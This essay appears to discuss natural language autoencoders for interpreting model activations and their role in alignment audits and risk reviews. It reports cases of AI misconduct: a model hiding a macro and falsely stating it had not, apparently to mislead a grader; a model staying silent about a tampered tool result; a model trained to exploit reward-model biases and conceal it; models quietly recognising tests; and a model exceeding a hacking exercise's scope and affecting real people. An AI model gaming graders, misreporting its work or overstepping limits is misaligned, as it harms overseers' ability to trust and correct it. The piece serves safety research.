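Anthropic's researchers used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such case, the descriptions mentioned Russian while the model was still reading the user's message, even before it reached a mention of vodka. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

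In another test, researchers had set a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

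In a more worrying case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a line of code stating that it had not. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

Results from the method also suggest that models often recognise that they are being tested without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this in 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive coding and on 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

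These percentages are useful for comparisons but not as measurements of how often the model recognises a test. The researchers sampled 50 tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. If the grader were wrong about just 1 per cent of descriptions, it would flag

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

of transcripts by mistake. The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that such errors are much rarer there, but they could be more common in text that resembles a test. The method can also miss real signs. In a simulated blackmail scenario, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly stated its suspicion, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely fell on the relevant passage.

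Nobody can directly observe whether a model recognises a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changes as it should. It rose when they steered the model's activations towards recognising a test, fell when they steered them away, and tended to fall when they rewrote test questions to sound more realistic. These results are good evidence that the descriptions reflect something relevant in the model.

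### How often the descriptions are wrong

The descriptions also contain made-up claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another language model split descriptions into claims and compare each one with the text the model had read. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly constant during training. Claims about the general topic were more reliable than specific ones. For a text about Korean historical records, a description might correctly identify the topic but name a source that does not appear in the text.

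Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

These checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. There is no original to compare with a claim about the model's internal processing, so researchers have to test it by intervening on the model. When Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet that rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit", descriptions of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The new line often ended in "mouse" or "house", but the steering worked only about half of the time.

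A formal language could help here without replacing English. Once a program has split a description into claims, it could store them in a fixed form, such as "the text names person X" or "the model predicts word Y". A string search could check the first claim, and the second would specify which output to look at after an intervention. A judge would still have to assess claims about themes.

Activation oracles, a related tool, answer an auditor's questions about activations. This is convenient, but the wording of a question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed their oracles' scores by up to 10 per cent. Using the same wording every time would make results easier to compare, but could also build the same bias into all of them.

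### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Other researchers had trained it on documents about an invented scientific paper, which listed 52 biases in the reward models that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting errors in the scoring.

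Auditing agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents without the autoencoder, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but no feature for exploiting a reward model. Describing the chocolate feature in logic or code wouldn't have revealed this motive, because the feature doesn't represent it.

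This is good evidence that free English helps auditors form hypotheses. But the method still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts, and it didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that the agents found. The choice of layer also mattered, since the text from autoencoders for a later layer often mentioned specific habits but not the reward model. When agents could search the documents that contained the invented paper, searching alone worked well.

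### What role this evidence plays in 2026

Anthropic recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming a finding by other methods before relying on it. In the language-switching case, for example, the explanation led to a search of the training data. The method generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, which takes too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training.

Such evidence is only one part of the case for a model's safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour in general. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and its alignment assessment of them. Descriptions of internals would mostly belong in the alignment assessment.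 One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which these descriptions can help investigate.

Outside reviewers often can't check explanations of a model's internals. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case on misalignment risk in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates risks from AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, which suggests that evidence about internals played only a small part in their judgement.

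Other reviews have relied on a wider range of evidence. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and also drew on the system card, outside research, its own measurements of the model's abilities and material that Anthropic shared privately. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic provided a private version of its risk report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. That review was about AI speeding up AI research, but similar access to a model's activations would let outsiders repeat tests of explanations.

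Shared definitions could also help investigations of incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines nine of 43 test runs in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a hacking exercise and affected real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, which had run the test, published its own investigation at the same time. If two teams study whether a model recognised that its targets were real, an agreed definition of "recognised" would help them tell whether they disagree about the evidence or about what the word means. None of these audits seems to have used a formal concept language.

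### The risk of false confidence

Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of interpretability for safety. Formal descriptions could increase this risk, because a program can confirm that a description is grammatical and consistent with other descriptions even if it misstates what the feature does. Readers of a report might take "passed all automatic checks" as evidence that the description is right.

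The capture-the-flag study gives some reason for concern, because participants tended to approve the rules they saw and so judged working rules more accurately than faulty ones. People familiar with formal methods were especially likely to be overconfident. But accuracy was similarly poor when the rules were in words, so the study doesn't show that the notation caused the errors, and people may trust any official-looking rule too much.

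Participants in the study by Boggust and colleagues asked more questions about what the English descriptions meant than about the regexes. The researchers take this as a sign that people can understand regexes with little training, which is probably true, but it could also mean that participants overlooked ambiguities in the regexes. For example, `[:field time:]` doesn't settle whether "noon" counts, and someone who thinks the pattern is exact may never ask. An auditor who notices that a label is vague at least knows there is a question to answer.

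Free English can create false confidence too, because a description of an activation may sound plausible even when it is wrong. But a wrong description is sometimes easier to spot than a wrong pattern such as `[:field musician:]`, because it may quote words that the text doesn't contain.

To measure the risk directly, researchers could give auditors both correct and incorrect descriptions of the same features, in English and in a formal language. The auditors would decide which descriptions to reject and state how sure they are. Researchers could also test whether auditors do better when each description comes with its test results. These might read "active in 61 of 100 matching passages from ordinary text; a judge model decided what counts as a time", followed by the passages where the description failed.
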